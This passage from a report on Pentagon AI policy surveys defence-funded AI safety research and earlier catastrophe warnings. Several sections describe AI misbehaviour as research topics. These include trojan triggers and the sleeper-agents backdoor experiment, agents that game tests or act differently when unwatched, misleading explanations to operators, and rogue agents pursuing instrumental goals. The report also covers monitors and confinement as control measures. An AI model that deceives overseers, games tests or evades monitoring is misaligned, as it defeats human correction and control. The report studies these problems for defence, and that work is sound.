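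Military contracts could influence AI companies more if Congress approved close to the $58.5 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI in 2027. A company that expected several billion dollars a year for software to direct drones might well hire staff and train models for that work. The contracts of 2025 and 2026 are too small to show whether this would happen.

### Whether contracts change safeguards

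Anthropic's case is direct evidence that a military customer can change a company's safeguards. The company agreed to drop most of its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude because the department asked. But the case also shows that the pressure can fail, because Anthropic kept two limits despite estimating that the full set of government measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. That was many times what the Pentagon would have paid it directly. The rest of the loss would have come from contractors and other customers who feared losing government work if they kept using Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures. The Pentagon therefore had more leverage through its influence over other companies than through its own contract. A smaller developer with fewer other customers might have given in.

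Some safeguards weakened without any public dispute. The commercial version of Claude comes with software that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes block it. In Claude Gov, this software can only record a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see. Secrecy is a good reason not to let a company read military prompts. But if a model on a classified network began to act outside its instructions, its makers would learn of it only if the department noticed and told them.

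Critics fear a more general decline in safety standards. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that general-purpose AI models have no agreed limits on risk of the kind that nuclear plants and other safety-critical systems must meet. In their view, AI companies and some safety organisations have set looser standards of their own instead, and use talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks to justify rapid military adoption. Their argument is awkward for anyone who wants the Pentagon to take Singularity-level risks seriously, because warning about those risks could help to sell the technology.

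Warren adds that "lawful" is a weak standard where no law applies, and no American law forbids lethal autonomous weapons. She also points out that the Pentagon's only public evidence of success with AI was how many people had used it. Supporters of the Pentagon can answer that its own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that it tests models before using them. Limits on use have loosened, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon now accepts a higher rate of dangerous errors, because it has not published its current or previous accepted rate.

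A handful of companies is too small a sample to show how common such concessions are. The Anthropic dispute left a detailed court record because the company refused to give way and sued. A company that quietly gave up a safeguard would leave no such record. Competition and a change of government could also have led companies to loosen their rules, even without military contracts. Separating these causes would require comparing the safeguards of companies that sought military work with those of similar companies that did not, but almost every leading American developer has sought it.

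### Whether the buyer could demand more evidence of safety

The Pentagon already has much of what it would need to test whether AI models evade or resist human oversight. Before it uses a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud providers test the model's security and compare its answers to realistic prompts with earlier results and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. They could be extended to check whether a model behaves differently when it appears that nobody is watching, tries to avoid monitoring, or interferes when someone shuts it down. Suppliers could also share the results of their own tests for such behaviour, at little extra cost where they already run them.

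The January strategy shows how quickly the department can set a condition. Hegseth ordered one clause into every AI contract, and within four months eight companies had agreed to similar terms for classified work. According to Horowitz's theory, strict conditions should be hard to adopt because they disrupt an organisation's routines. This clause is a poor test of the theory because it disrupted the suppliers' routines rather than the department's. People inside the Pentagon would resist far more if a rule made commanders give up a useful model because it failed a test for deception.

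The department would also have to want such a rule. In September, its AI chief responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", Graham reports. But the department could require evidence from suppliers without buying less AI, especially if several suppliers compete for its contracts. A company that earns 0.03% of its revenue from the Pentagon could refuse an expensive test, but refusing would be harder for one that hopes for a share of a much larger AI budget.

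Congress could impose the requirement instead. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. Such reports would cover failures that testers missed, but the supplier of a model like Claude Gov cannot see what happens on a classified network, so the law would also have to make the Pentagon report incidents.

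## Safety research that defence and intelligence agencies have funded

Buyers can only require tests that already exist. Since at least 2017, American defence and intelligence agencies have funded research on how to test AI and make it more dependable. Nearly all of this research began with worries about ordinary failure or sabotage, such as a drone misreading a road or an enemy tampering with a model. Some of the methods could also help people keep control of AI systems more capable than they are.

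| Programme | Period | Aim | Outcome so far | Help against loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (DARPA) | 2017–21 | Let users understand a model's decisions | Prototypes, but no method that scales to the largest models | Some |
| Assured Autonomy (DARPA) | From 2018 | Prove and monitor the safety of machines that learn | Monitors with simple backup controllers | Some |
| GARD (DARPA) | 2020–24 | Defend models against deceptive inputs | Shared testing software, but no general defence | Little |
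| TrojAI (IARPA) | 2020–24 | Find hidden triggers in trained models | Good detection in smaller models; removal unsolved | Some |
| AIQ (DARPA) | From 2025 | Guarantee mathematically what a model can do | Early theory and tests | Some |
| SABER (DARPA) | From 2025 | Attack battlefield AI to find its weaknesses | Field trials, mostly secret | Little |
| AI Forge (DARPA and partners) | From 2026 | Understand, control and protect advanced AI | No projects under way in August 2026 | Direct, in part |
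| DICE (DARPA) | From 2026 | Let many AI agents cooperate without a central controller | Call for proposals | Mixed |

### Explanations, backups and attacks

DARPA planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. Its teams built systems that explained how they had identified events in multimedia data or chosen actions in simulated missions. DARPA assumed that the most accurate methods would be the hardest to explain.

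That problem has persisted since the programme ended. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the research plan for its newest programme, says many current methods show only that a feature mattered, not what caused the decision. It also warns that automated explanations can be fluent but false. False explanations are a nuisance in a tool that sorts photographs, but a system trying to mislead its operators could use them to do so. Explanations that increased the operators' trust would make the deception more harmful.

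Assured Autonomy covered vehicles and aircraft that contain learned software. One test case was a Boeing neural network that used a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway. Researchers tried to prove what they could about the network in advance, then added a monitor that would hand control to a simpler, trusted program if the network strayed. This works when the simple program can recognise danger and has a safe action, such as braking. It offers less protection against a system whose plans neither the monitor nor its designers can interpret.

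DARPA's GARD program (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) addressed inputs that an enemy has altered to fool a model, such as a sticker that makes a vision system misread a sign. It produced public software for testing defences, and DARPA passed that software to the Pentagon's AI office in 2024. Many defences published in those years failed once attackers adapted to them.

DARPA's SABER programme will test such attacks outside the laboratory. In *SABER*, DARPA admits that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". It is assembling a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack ground and air vehicles that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. The team will work with varying amounts of knowledge about its targets, in trials lasting at least a week. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently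 Asked Questions* (2025) excludes large language models and other foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's AI agents. SABER will look for weaknesses and share them with the defenders, but it will not fund defences.

### Searching a model for hidden triggers

TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, dealt with faults that attackers plant in models. A model with a trojan works normally until its input contains a trigger, then does what the attacker wants. For example, an attacker could slip a few hundred altered photographs into the training data so that a model reads any stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. Ordinary tests would miss this because testers wouldn't think to include a stop sign with a yellow square.

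*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of IARPA's programme on trojans in AI models. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, began it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover removing trojans as well as finding them. The government's testers trained many clean and poisoned models for research teams to tell apart, and two methods did best.

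Weight analysis examines only a model's weights, the numbers set during training. A detector learns from known examples how the weights of poisoned models tend to differ from those of clean ones. The method is fast because it doesn't run the suspect model, but it needs a set of similar models for comparison and works less well as models grow.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour. For an image model, it goes like this:

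1. Choose one possible answer, such as "speed limit".
2. Search for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer whatever sign is in the picture. The search adjusts the patch's shape and colours step by step, keeping changes that make the answer more likely and penalising size.
3. Repeat this for every other answer and compare the patches.

If making the model give most answers takes a patch covering a third of the picture, but making it answer "speed limit" takes only a tiny square, the model probably has a trojan. The method can raise false alarms, because clean models pick up "natural trojans" when they learn a misleading shortcut, such as treating grass as evidence of a cow.

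Triggers are far harder to find in language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 3 × 10²³ triggers just five fragments long, and an attacker can also use an idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger instead of a phrase. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" for this reason.

In one language-model round, the four best detectors separated clean from poisoned models perfectly. When testers tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, some did much worse, and the worst did little better than guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and detectors for an earlier question-answering round had lost little accuracy in a similar test. Nobody in the programme found a way to be certain that a trojan was gone.

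TrojAI is relevant to loss of control because a deceptive AI system might look much like a model with a trojan from outside, behaving well in tests and badly once it had an opportunity. Reese and colleagues discuss the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiments, in which researchers trained a language model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better.

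The resemblance has limits. TrojAI's testers planted the triggers themselves, so they knew which models contained them. Nobody has a large labelled set of models that became deceptive without anyone intending it, so a detector would have little to learn from. A model that had developed its own aims might also respond to any sign that nobody was watching, which would leave no single trigger to find. The programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion weights, advanced reasoning models or AI agents, which are the systems of most concern.

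### What it would take to guarantee a model

Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) starts from a weakness in testing. Patrick Shafto, who runs the programme, says there is essentially no way to guarantee or even predict how a model will perform in use. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a 2026 talk on the programme's first year, he presented promising approaches but not a finished guarantee.

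Suppose that testers give a model 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and see no dangerous errors. If the true error rate were one in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can be about 95% confident that the rate is lower. A service handling ten million tasks a day could still make thousands of dangerous errors in that time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below three in a million per task, the testers would need about a million tasks without an error. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a much stricter limit, about three in a million for the whole risk of losing control.

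The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the model behaves the same way on both. In its research plan for AI Forge, DARPA accepts that capable agents can learn that they are being tested and "game" the test. If a model does this, even a billion clean results might provide no evidence of how it behaves outside testing.

AIQ's researchers hope to replace some of this brute-force testing with theory. DARPA's *AIQ* notes, as an example, that nothing ensures a model will give the same answer when someone slightly rewords a question. If mathematicians could prove how performance on one set of tasks limits performance on another, testers would need far fewer trials. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announces a $3.7 million contract to build the framework for testing these ideas.

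A guarantee about a model's capabilities could help with control, because operators need to know whether the model can write its own attack software before they decide how closely to confine it. But AIQ is mainly about what a model can do rather than what it will choose to do.

### Programmes begun in 2026

AI Forge comes closer to addressing the danger Good described than any of the older programmes. DARPA runs it with two civilian bodies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards agency. The programme's research plan, published in June 2026, sets 15 challenges in understanding AI, controlling it and protecting it from attack. One stated aim of the control work is to maintain "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". Researchers are to study how to confine untrusted agents, correct them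 while they run, and test them for deception.

By autumn the organisers had revised the challenges. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists a separate challenge on controlling AI that does research and development by itself, and keeps one from the June plan on checking scientific results that exceed human expertise. In his slides for *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026), Matthew Marge, the DARPA manager in charge, had put "recursive self-improvement" beside two commercial models released in February 2026. He probably meant that models now help to build their successors, not that runaway self-improvement had begun. Still, a defence agency had asked universities to work on an early form of Good's problem.

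The funding is modest. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), Marge offered $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects of up to a year. One $3 million project for each of the original 15 challenges would cost $45 million, less than 0.1% of the $58.5 billion the Pentagon requested for AI in 2027. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions in August but no active projects. A year is also short for problems without settled methods, although successful teams may get further awards.

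In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told DARPA to start such a programme, and eight leading AI companies helped to choose the challenges. This fits Posen's prediction that armed forces take on new work when civilian leaders push them. Horowitz's theory also fits the evidence fairly well, since DARPA was funding research on dependable AI years before the Pentagon made any strict safety test a condition of buying AI. The companies provide computing power and access to their models, but their role also gives them a say in which faults in their products the government studies.

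DARPA presents AI Forge partly as a way to speed up the adoption of AI, arguing that commanders will use systems they can trust. If the research succeeds, it may therefore lead commanders to use powerful systems in more places. That could be safer than using those systems without the research, but only if the tests can also lead someone to reject a system.

*Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* describes a DARPA programme with the same tension. The programme aims to build large groups of AI agents that pursue a mission together without a central controller. The document lists agents "going rogue by developing instrumental goals misaligned with mission" among the problems to solve. An instrumental goal, such as acquiring more computing power, is one that a system adopts as a step towards another goal. DARPA's wording is unusually close to the language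 of people who worry about loss of control. DARPA limits DICE to simulations and wants the group to suppress misbehaviour by its members. But the system would be hard to switch off by design, because it must keep working when links break or agents are lost.

### How often reliability research helps with control

Six of the eight programmes aimed mainly to make a tool reliable or secure. Four of those six could also help against loss of control: Explainable AI by supporting oversight, Assured Autonomy by providing monitors and backups, TrojAI by searching for hidden behaviour, and AIQ by improving the evidence about what a model can do. GARD and SABER help less because they protect a system from outsiders and do not address the risk that the system itself might work against its operators.

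That count overstates the older programmes' contribution. They developed their methods on vehicles, image classifiers and fairly small language models, and nobody has shown that those methods would work on a system more capable than its users. The programmes have probably done more for control by training researchers and producing public tests than by solving any part of the problem. TrojAI's datasets and public leaderboard, for instance, let outside researchers try their own detectors.

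### Jason Matheny at IARPA

Most managers started these programmes for ordinary military or intelligence reasons. Jason Matheny is the best-known of those who were already concerned about human extinction when they arrived. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), written when he worked in public health, he argued that even a very unlikely catastrophe deserves attention if it would prevent all future lives. As an example, he assumed a one-in-a-million chance that an asteroid would kill everyone this century, a $20 billion defence that would halve that chance, and a future population of 10 billion lasting 1.6 million years. The defence would then save an expected 8 billion years of life, at $2.50 per year of life. Shulman and Thornley warn governments against relying on this kind of argument from future generations.

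Matheny joined IARPA in 2009 and directed it from 2015 to 2018. As a programme manager he ran a forecasting tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation, in which teams competed from 2011 to predict world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, outperformed its rivals by so much that IARPA stopped funding them after two years. The tournament showed that an agency could measure and improve its own forecasts. That is useful for any danger that has not yet happened, although the tournament was not about extinction.

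As director of IARPA, Matheny could influence the whole agency without needing a new budget line. IARPA began programmes to screen DNA sequences for dangerous functions and to detect engineered organisms. Matheny said in talks that before funding a technology, staff had to consider how soon a rival or a terrorist group could turn it into a weapon and whether the United States would regret having developed it. He also requested a 2017 Harvard study of AI and national security, in which Greg Allen and Taniel Chan recommended that the Pentagon set up an organisation for AI safety.

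TrojAI is harder to credit to Matheny. IARPA announced it some months after he left, so much of the planning probably took place while he was in charge. But a 2017 paper on poisoned image classifiers had already made the threat visible to anyone in the field, and IARPA justified the programme by the danger of sabotage, so another director might well have approved it. Matheny's clearest achievement is the forecasting tournament, which he managed himself. He shares the credit for the other programmes with the managers who proposed and ran them, and nobody can tell which programmes another director would have turned down.

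Like a DARPA programme manager, Matheny could choose what his agency funded only while he stayed in the job. After leaving IARPA, he founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019, worked in the White House from 2021 and became president of RAND in 2022. He could still influence policy from each of those posts.

### What civilian agencies fund

A civilian body, the UK AI Security Institute, does Britain's main work on this danger. It began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million and is part of the science department. Its staff test leading companies' models for dangerous abilities, including the ability to escape human oversight. The institute also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project, launched in 2025 with £15 million, supports work on keeping advanced AI under human control.

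The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a civilian body partly modelled on DARPA, launched Safeguarded AI with £59 million. Under the original plan, researchers would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what must never happen there. A powerful AI system would then propose an action, together with a proof that the action would not cause any of those things. A much simpler program, which people can understand, would check the proof and reject the action if the proof failed.

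With this design, operators don't need to trust the powerful system or understand how it thinks, so the design suits superintelligence better than most of the Pentagon's programmes do. Its weak point is the model of the world. A proof that the grid stays within limits gives little assurance if the model leaves out the engineers whom the AI could bribe or mislead. A model that accounts for such people is difficult to write for a grid and may be impossible to write for a whole society.

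Civilian research is not necessarily better, and some defence work is open. TrojAI published its data, while SABER requires security clearances for its field trials and DARPA's approval before publication. Still, a civilian institute can more easily share results with other countries, and can make loss of control its main concern without first explaining how that risk relates to combat. A defence agency's advantage is that it works for an organisation that will use the systems and could make a new test mandatory, if it has enough staff to do so.

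### The Responsible AI office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined that last step in October 2026. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is supposed to help the rest of the department follow six principles on matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. Military Times reports that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were still incomplete in April. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganised. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

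The auditors also surveyed ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on six projects had identified risks in using the system in the field, and that most had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. But officials on four said their requirements did not match the principles, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Ten projects chosen by auditors cannot represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon agreed to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

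The division deals mainly with today's tools, so filling its posts would not by itself reduce the danger from superintelligence. The shortage still matters because a test DARPA develops protects people only if someone in the department requires it, runs it and acts on the result. The independent weapons testers have also lost people. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered their office cut from 126 civilian posts to 30, though staffing later partly recovered.

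In January Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system's aims match people's, but he may have meant something looser. The remark would not encourage a manager to delay a useful system because of a doubtful test result.

### What a list of programmes leaves out

The most obvious gap in this list is secret work, which could include research by intelligence agencies on how to contain a dangerous model. SABER's results may also stay classified. The list also omits small studies funded within broad budget lines, and planning bodies such as the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee. Announcements seldom give a programme's total cost, so the eight entries could represent a large effort or a small one.

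Other omissions make the record look better than it is. Nobody publishes the proposals that DARPA and IARPA turned down, so researchers may have offered to work on loss of control years earlier and found no sponsor. A list of safety programmes leaves out the larger sums that the same agencies and the armed forces spend on making AI more capable. It also doesn't show whether anyone used the research. The Pentagon has had GARD's testing software since 2024, but there is no public record of how many systems it has tested with the software, or whether it has rejected any because of the results.

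## Earlier warnings of catastrophe and how defence planners answered them

AI is not the first danger outside ordinary military planning that people have warned the Pentagon about. Since the 1970s, scientists, officers and consultants have warned it about nuclear winter, abrupt climate change, asteroid strikes, new diseases, and a change in warfare large enough to make existing forces obsolete. Planners could not have foreseen any of these by extending last year's figures. The cases differ in who gave the warning, how good the evidence was, who paid to study it, and whether the Pentagon changed its plans or budget.

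### Nuclear winter

In 1942, physicists wondered whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and they soon ruled it out by calculation. Nobody has been able to rule out nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from cities and forests set alight in a nuclear war would cool much of the earth. If enough of the smoke rose above the rain clouds, it could block sunlight for months or years, and harvests would fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

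Two chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, drew attention in 1982 to the smoke a nuclear war would produce. In December 1983 five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a fuller estimate of its effects in the journal *Science*, in a paper that became known as TTAPS after their initials. For several imagined wars, they estimated how much would burn and how much sunlight the smoke would absorb, then used a computer model to calculate the cooling. In their most striking result, as given in GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (1986), bombs with a combined yield of 100 megatons, less than 1% of the American and Soviet total, could cool the earth's surface by 20–40°C, and temperatures might not recover for several months.

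The model was crude. It represented the atmosphere only as a vertical column, so it left out the sea's warming of coastal land, and it spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere from the start. The five scientists acknowledged that oceans would reduce the cooling.

The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency had already agreed, early in 1983, to fund a study by the National Academy of Sciences. The academy reported in December 1984 that there was a "clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone, but that too much was unknown to give reliable figures. The agency's own staff also took the idea seriously, and one of their briefing charts from February 1984 refers to "atmospheric trauma" (National Security Archive, 2022).

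Congress passed a law requiring the defence secretary to review the science on nuclear war's climatic effects, assess its implications for nuclear strategy, arms control and civil defence, and explain how he would act on them. Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, accepted that a major nuclear war might cool the northern hemisphere but said that nobody could predict by how much. The amount of smoke was especially uncertain. In a Pentagon-funded study of 3,500 hypothetical targets, which excluded cities, researchers had estimated between 30 and almost 300 times less smoke than TTAPS assumed for similar fires.

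Weinberger concluded that existing policy was "fundamentally sound" and used a warning about America's own arsenal to support programmes the administration already wanted. He argued that the possible effects on the climate made its new weapons and command systems more urgent, because they would help to deter a war. He also presented the Strategic Defense Initiative as a possible answer, since it would destroy warheads before they could start fires. Sagan told a House hearing that he would give the report a "D" if a graduate student had written it, or a "C minus" on a good day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*.

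Weinberger had some grounds for caution. Exploding bombs closer to the ground, for example, might start fewer fires but cause more fallout, and nobody had the figures to say which was worse. But the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought the evidence could not rule out either months of freezing temperatures or a complete absence of long-term effects. When planners are this unsure about an enemy's weapons, they often prepare for the worse case. Weinberger instead kept the existing plans until scientists knew more.

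A year later, GAO found that defence officials "neither planned nor contemplated any actions" in response to the theory. One official on the Joint Chiefs' planning staff said that target planners counted only the damage from the immediate blast. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, consultants had warned the Defense Nuclear Agency that moving people from cities to the countryside might not improve their long-term chances of survival. But GAO found that the Defense Department did not see either of two early studies of the theory's policy implications as a reason to act. Congress was dissatisfied with Weinberger's report and ordered another.

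The Pentagon's budget for studying how dangerous the smoke would be grew from $400,000 in fiscal 1983 to a planned $2.5 million in 1986. Total federal funding was $5.5 million in 1986, although the scientists who drafted the research plan had offered options of up to $14 million. The Strategic Defense Initiative cost an average of about $3 billion a year over its life, more than a thousand times what the Pentagon planned to spend on the smoke research in 1986.

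War plans are secret, so officials may have made changes that outsiders could not see. The article *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* notes that the Pentagon did not adopt the reforms that some analysts drew from nuclear winter theory, and that it still wanted large warheads and planned to attack cities. Weinberger denied that the United States targeted civilians, but GAO pointed out that this left open how many military and industrial targets lay in or near cities, where fires would produce the most smoke. Later cuts in the arsenal are weak evidence that the warning worked, because the total yield of American weapons had already fallen by nearly three-quarters in about twenty years before most people had heard of nuclear winter. Yields fell partly because more accurate weapons could be smaller.

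Congress asked for another review in the NDAA for fiscal 2021, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains American warheads, paid for it. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) proposed four wars for scientists to model, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The study committee ran no climate models itself, and its instructions excluded radioactive fallout. It found that some of the largest gaps in knowledge were those Weinberger had found forty years earlier, including how cities would burn and how much smoke they would produce. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided. A ministry that waits for certainty before it changes its plans may therefore wait for decades, especially if it spends little on reducing the uncertainty.

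### A sudden change of climate

In 2003 the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small internal think tank, commissioned a study of another climatic shock. Its director, Andrew Marshall, wanted to know which countries a rapid change in climate would hurt or help and what conditions American forces might face. The Pentagon paid two consultants about $100,000 for the study, according to the Associated Press.

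*An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications* (Schwartz and Randall, 2003) bases its scenario on a real event. Ice from Greenland shows that temperatures there fell by about 3°C some 8,200 years ago, after a long warming. A likely cause was a collapse of the ocean current that carries warm water into the North Atlantic. Melting ice and extra rain can make the sea there less salty and therefore less dense, so less of it sinks and the current slows. In the scenario, this happens around 2010. Northern Europe cools by up to 3°C within ten years, droughts ruin harvests elsewhere, and countries fight over food, water and energy.

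The scientists whom Schwartz and Randall consulted warned that the scenario was extreme. They thought such changes would probably affect only a few regions and might be much smaller. The two consultants presented the scenario as plausible but not as the most likely future. They made seven recommendations, including better climate models, rehearsals for mass migration and famine, and research on ways to control the climate.

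*Fortune* magazine obtained the study in early 2004, and newspapers around the world reported on it. Marshall then said that "much of what this study predicts is still speculation", according to AFP's *Pentagon downplays report on climate change that it commissioned* (2004). His spokesman told the Associated Press that the study had not fully met Marshall's needs and would not go to Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld.

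The imagined freeze did not arrive in the 2010s, and no storm made The Hague unliveable in 2007. The study presented a scenario, not a forecast, so these misses do not refute it. But its exact dates and places, which helped attract attention in 2004, later made it look foolish. Anyone who writes superintelligence scenarios for a defence ministry faces the same choice between vividness and credibility.

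Congress achieved more by passing a law that required the Pentagon to consider climate change in its 2010 defence review, the first time the department's main strategy document had to do so. CNAS, a Washington think tank that held a dinner for defence leaders on the subject in 2009, noticed some discomfort, particularly in the ground forces, about treating climate change as a security threat. The review nevertheless named climate change and energy as "two key issues" for future security, according to the environmental institute EESI. The law dealt with climate change in general, and it is unclear whether the 2003 scenario influenced it.

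The change lasted until March 2025, when defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review to remove references to climate change from mission statements and military plans. The Pentagon also cancelled more than 90 studies, only some of them about climate, despite the headline of the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon axes 91 climate studies Hegseth spurns as ‘crap’* (2025). Scientific American reports that Hegseth's order made an exception for protecting bases against extreme weather. Bases need dry runways whatever causes a flood, so that work could continue without the references to climate change that had helped to justify it.

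### Asteroids

Astronomers, rather than military officers, first persuaded Congress to take asteroids seriously. In March 1989 an asteroid several hundred metres across passed through a point where Earth had been six hours earlier. Congress commissioned a survey of the threat, whose report appeared in 1992, but the Air Force appears not to have taken part. In July 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left scars visible from Earth.

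Some Air Force officers did want the job of planetary defence. NASA's *National Policy and Planning* lists SPACECAST 2020, a 1994 Air Force white paper, as part of the background to today's policy. Urias et al. (1996), in *Planetary defense*, called for a system to protect the earth but admitted that this was "not an assigned or approved mission" of the Air Force or the Pentagon. France (2000), an Air Force lieutenant colonel, blamed what he called the "giggle factor" in *Planetary Defense*: senior defence officials and scientists raised their eyebrows when anyone mentioned the subject, and even its supporters joked about it.

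NASA got the work but, for years, very little money to do it. A 2005 law gave the agency a search target for 2020. The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* reports that for the next five years the survey had less than $4 million a year, less than NASA headquarters spent on staff travel. In 2010 the White House proposed five times as much, and by the end of the decade the budget had reached $150 million. NASA formally took on planetary defence in 2016, three years after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, according to Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*. The explosion may have helped, but the budget had already begun to rise.

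Asteroid surveys were probably easier for NASA to take on than for the Air Force, because finding asteroids is astronomy and NASA already employed astronomers. NASA could also defend the surveys as science if they found no dangerous object, while an Air Force general would have had to take money from aircraft to pay for them.

The armed forces still help search for asteroids. The Air Force and NASA ran a search together from 1995 to 2007, and NASA's programme now coordinates observations from Space Force equipment that also tracks satellites. A 2023 national plan gives the Pentagon 14 tasks, according to the American Foreign Policy Council, which favours a larger military role. David discusses a proposal to move the whole mission to the Space Force because it has more money. Work on loss of control could be divided in the same way, with a civilian agency in charge and defence agencies lending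 computers, secure buildings and people who know how to attack a system.

### RNA vaccines

Public health experts had warned of pandemics for decades, but DARPA funded vaccines for a narrower reason. Troops may have to deploy to places with dangerous diseases before they are immune, and waiting for immunity delays the mission. DARPA gives this as the motive for its ADEPT:PROTECT programme, which sought almost immediate protection against diseases that had no vaccine.

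A conventional vaccine contains a weakened or dead virus or bacterium, or part of one, which teaches the immune system to recognise the real thing. A nucleic acid vaccine instead contains genetic instructions that the patient's cells follow to make the part the immune system needs to recognise. Scientists can adapt it to a new disease by changing the instructions while keeping much of the manufacturing process. According to DARPA's *Adept/P3*, the agency began investing in such vaccines in 2011, when few people outside the field had heard of them.

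In October 2013 the agency awarded up to $25 million to Moderna, then a young biotechnology company. The trade magazine GEN reported that the grant could run for five years and followed $0.7 million for early work. Moderna (2013) said that the research would cover natural diseases and "engineered biological threats", so the project was also a defence against a possible enemy. In December 2020 American regulators authorised the company's RNA vaccine against Covid-19.

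DARPA's part in that success is easy to exaggerate. The 2013 award was mainly for RNA that would make the body produce antibodies directly, giving temporary protection while scientists developed a vaccine. Moderna had other investors, and university scientists had studied RNA for decades. DARPA's account comes from a timeline of its own achievements, where the agency has little reason to dwell on projects that failed. Nobody knows how much later the Covid vaccine would have arrived without DARPA.

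The money was still well spent, given what was known in 2013. Even without a pandemic, soldiers would have caught tropical diseases, and an enemy might have used a biological weapon. Schwartz and Randall had recommended "no-regrets strategies" against climate change, meaning measures worth taking even if the catastrophe never happens. The vaccine research was such a measure, and some research on controlling AI could be another, because a monitor that detects deceptive AI systems might also detect faulty ones.

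### Andrew Marshall and the revolution in military affairs

Marshall is better known for a warning about war itself. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Soviet military writers argued that sensors, computers and accurate long-range weapons would together transform fighting. Marshall agreed. The 1991 Gulf War gave the argument a public demonstration when American guided bombs hit individual buildings. In 1992 Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer on Marshall's staff, wrote an assessment arguing that the new technology would matter most to armed forces that also changed their organisation and methods. The idea became known as the revolution in military affairs.

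In the 1990s the phrase spread through official strategy, and Rumsfeld made "transformation" his programme when he became defence secretary in 2001. The effect of Marshall's office is harder to judge. The Pentagon had been developing guided weapons since the Vietnam War and stealth aircraft since the 1970s, so it would have had both without him. He probably had more influence on how officers understood these weapons and what they asked for next. The new ideas worked much better against Iraq's army in 2003 than against the insurgents who followed it.

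Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment from its creation in 1973 until 2015, so he could wait for an idea to catch on without needing a successor to continue the work. According to CNAS (2025), the office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million a year, about one dollar in every 40,000 the Pentagon spent. CNAS credits the office with foreseeing China's military challenge several decades early, but it was defending the office against closure, and an office that studies many possible futures will sometimes be right.

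On 13 March 2025 Hegseth ordered the "disestablishment" of the Office of Net Assessment. He told managers to move its staff to other jobs and cancel its contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department would rebuild the office "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities", according to Bertuca's *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025). *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, argued that the closure would turn the Pentagon's attention to short-term problems.

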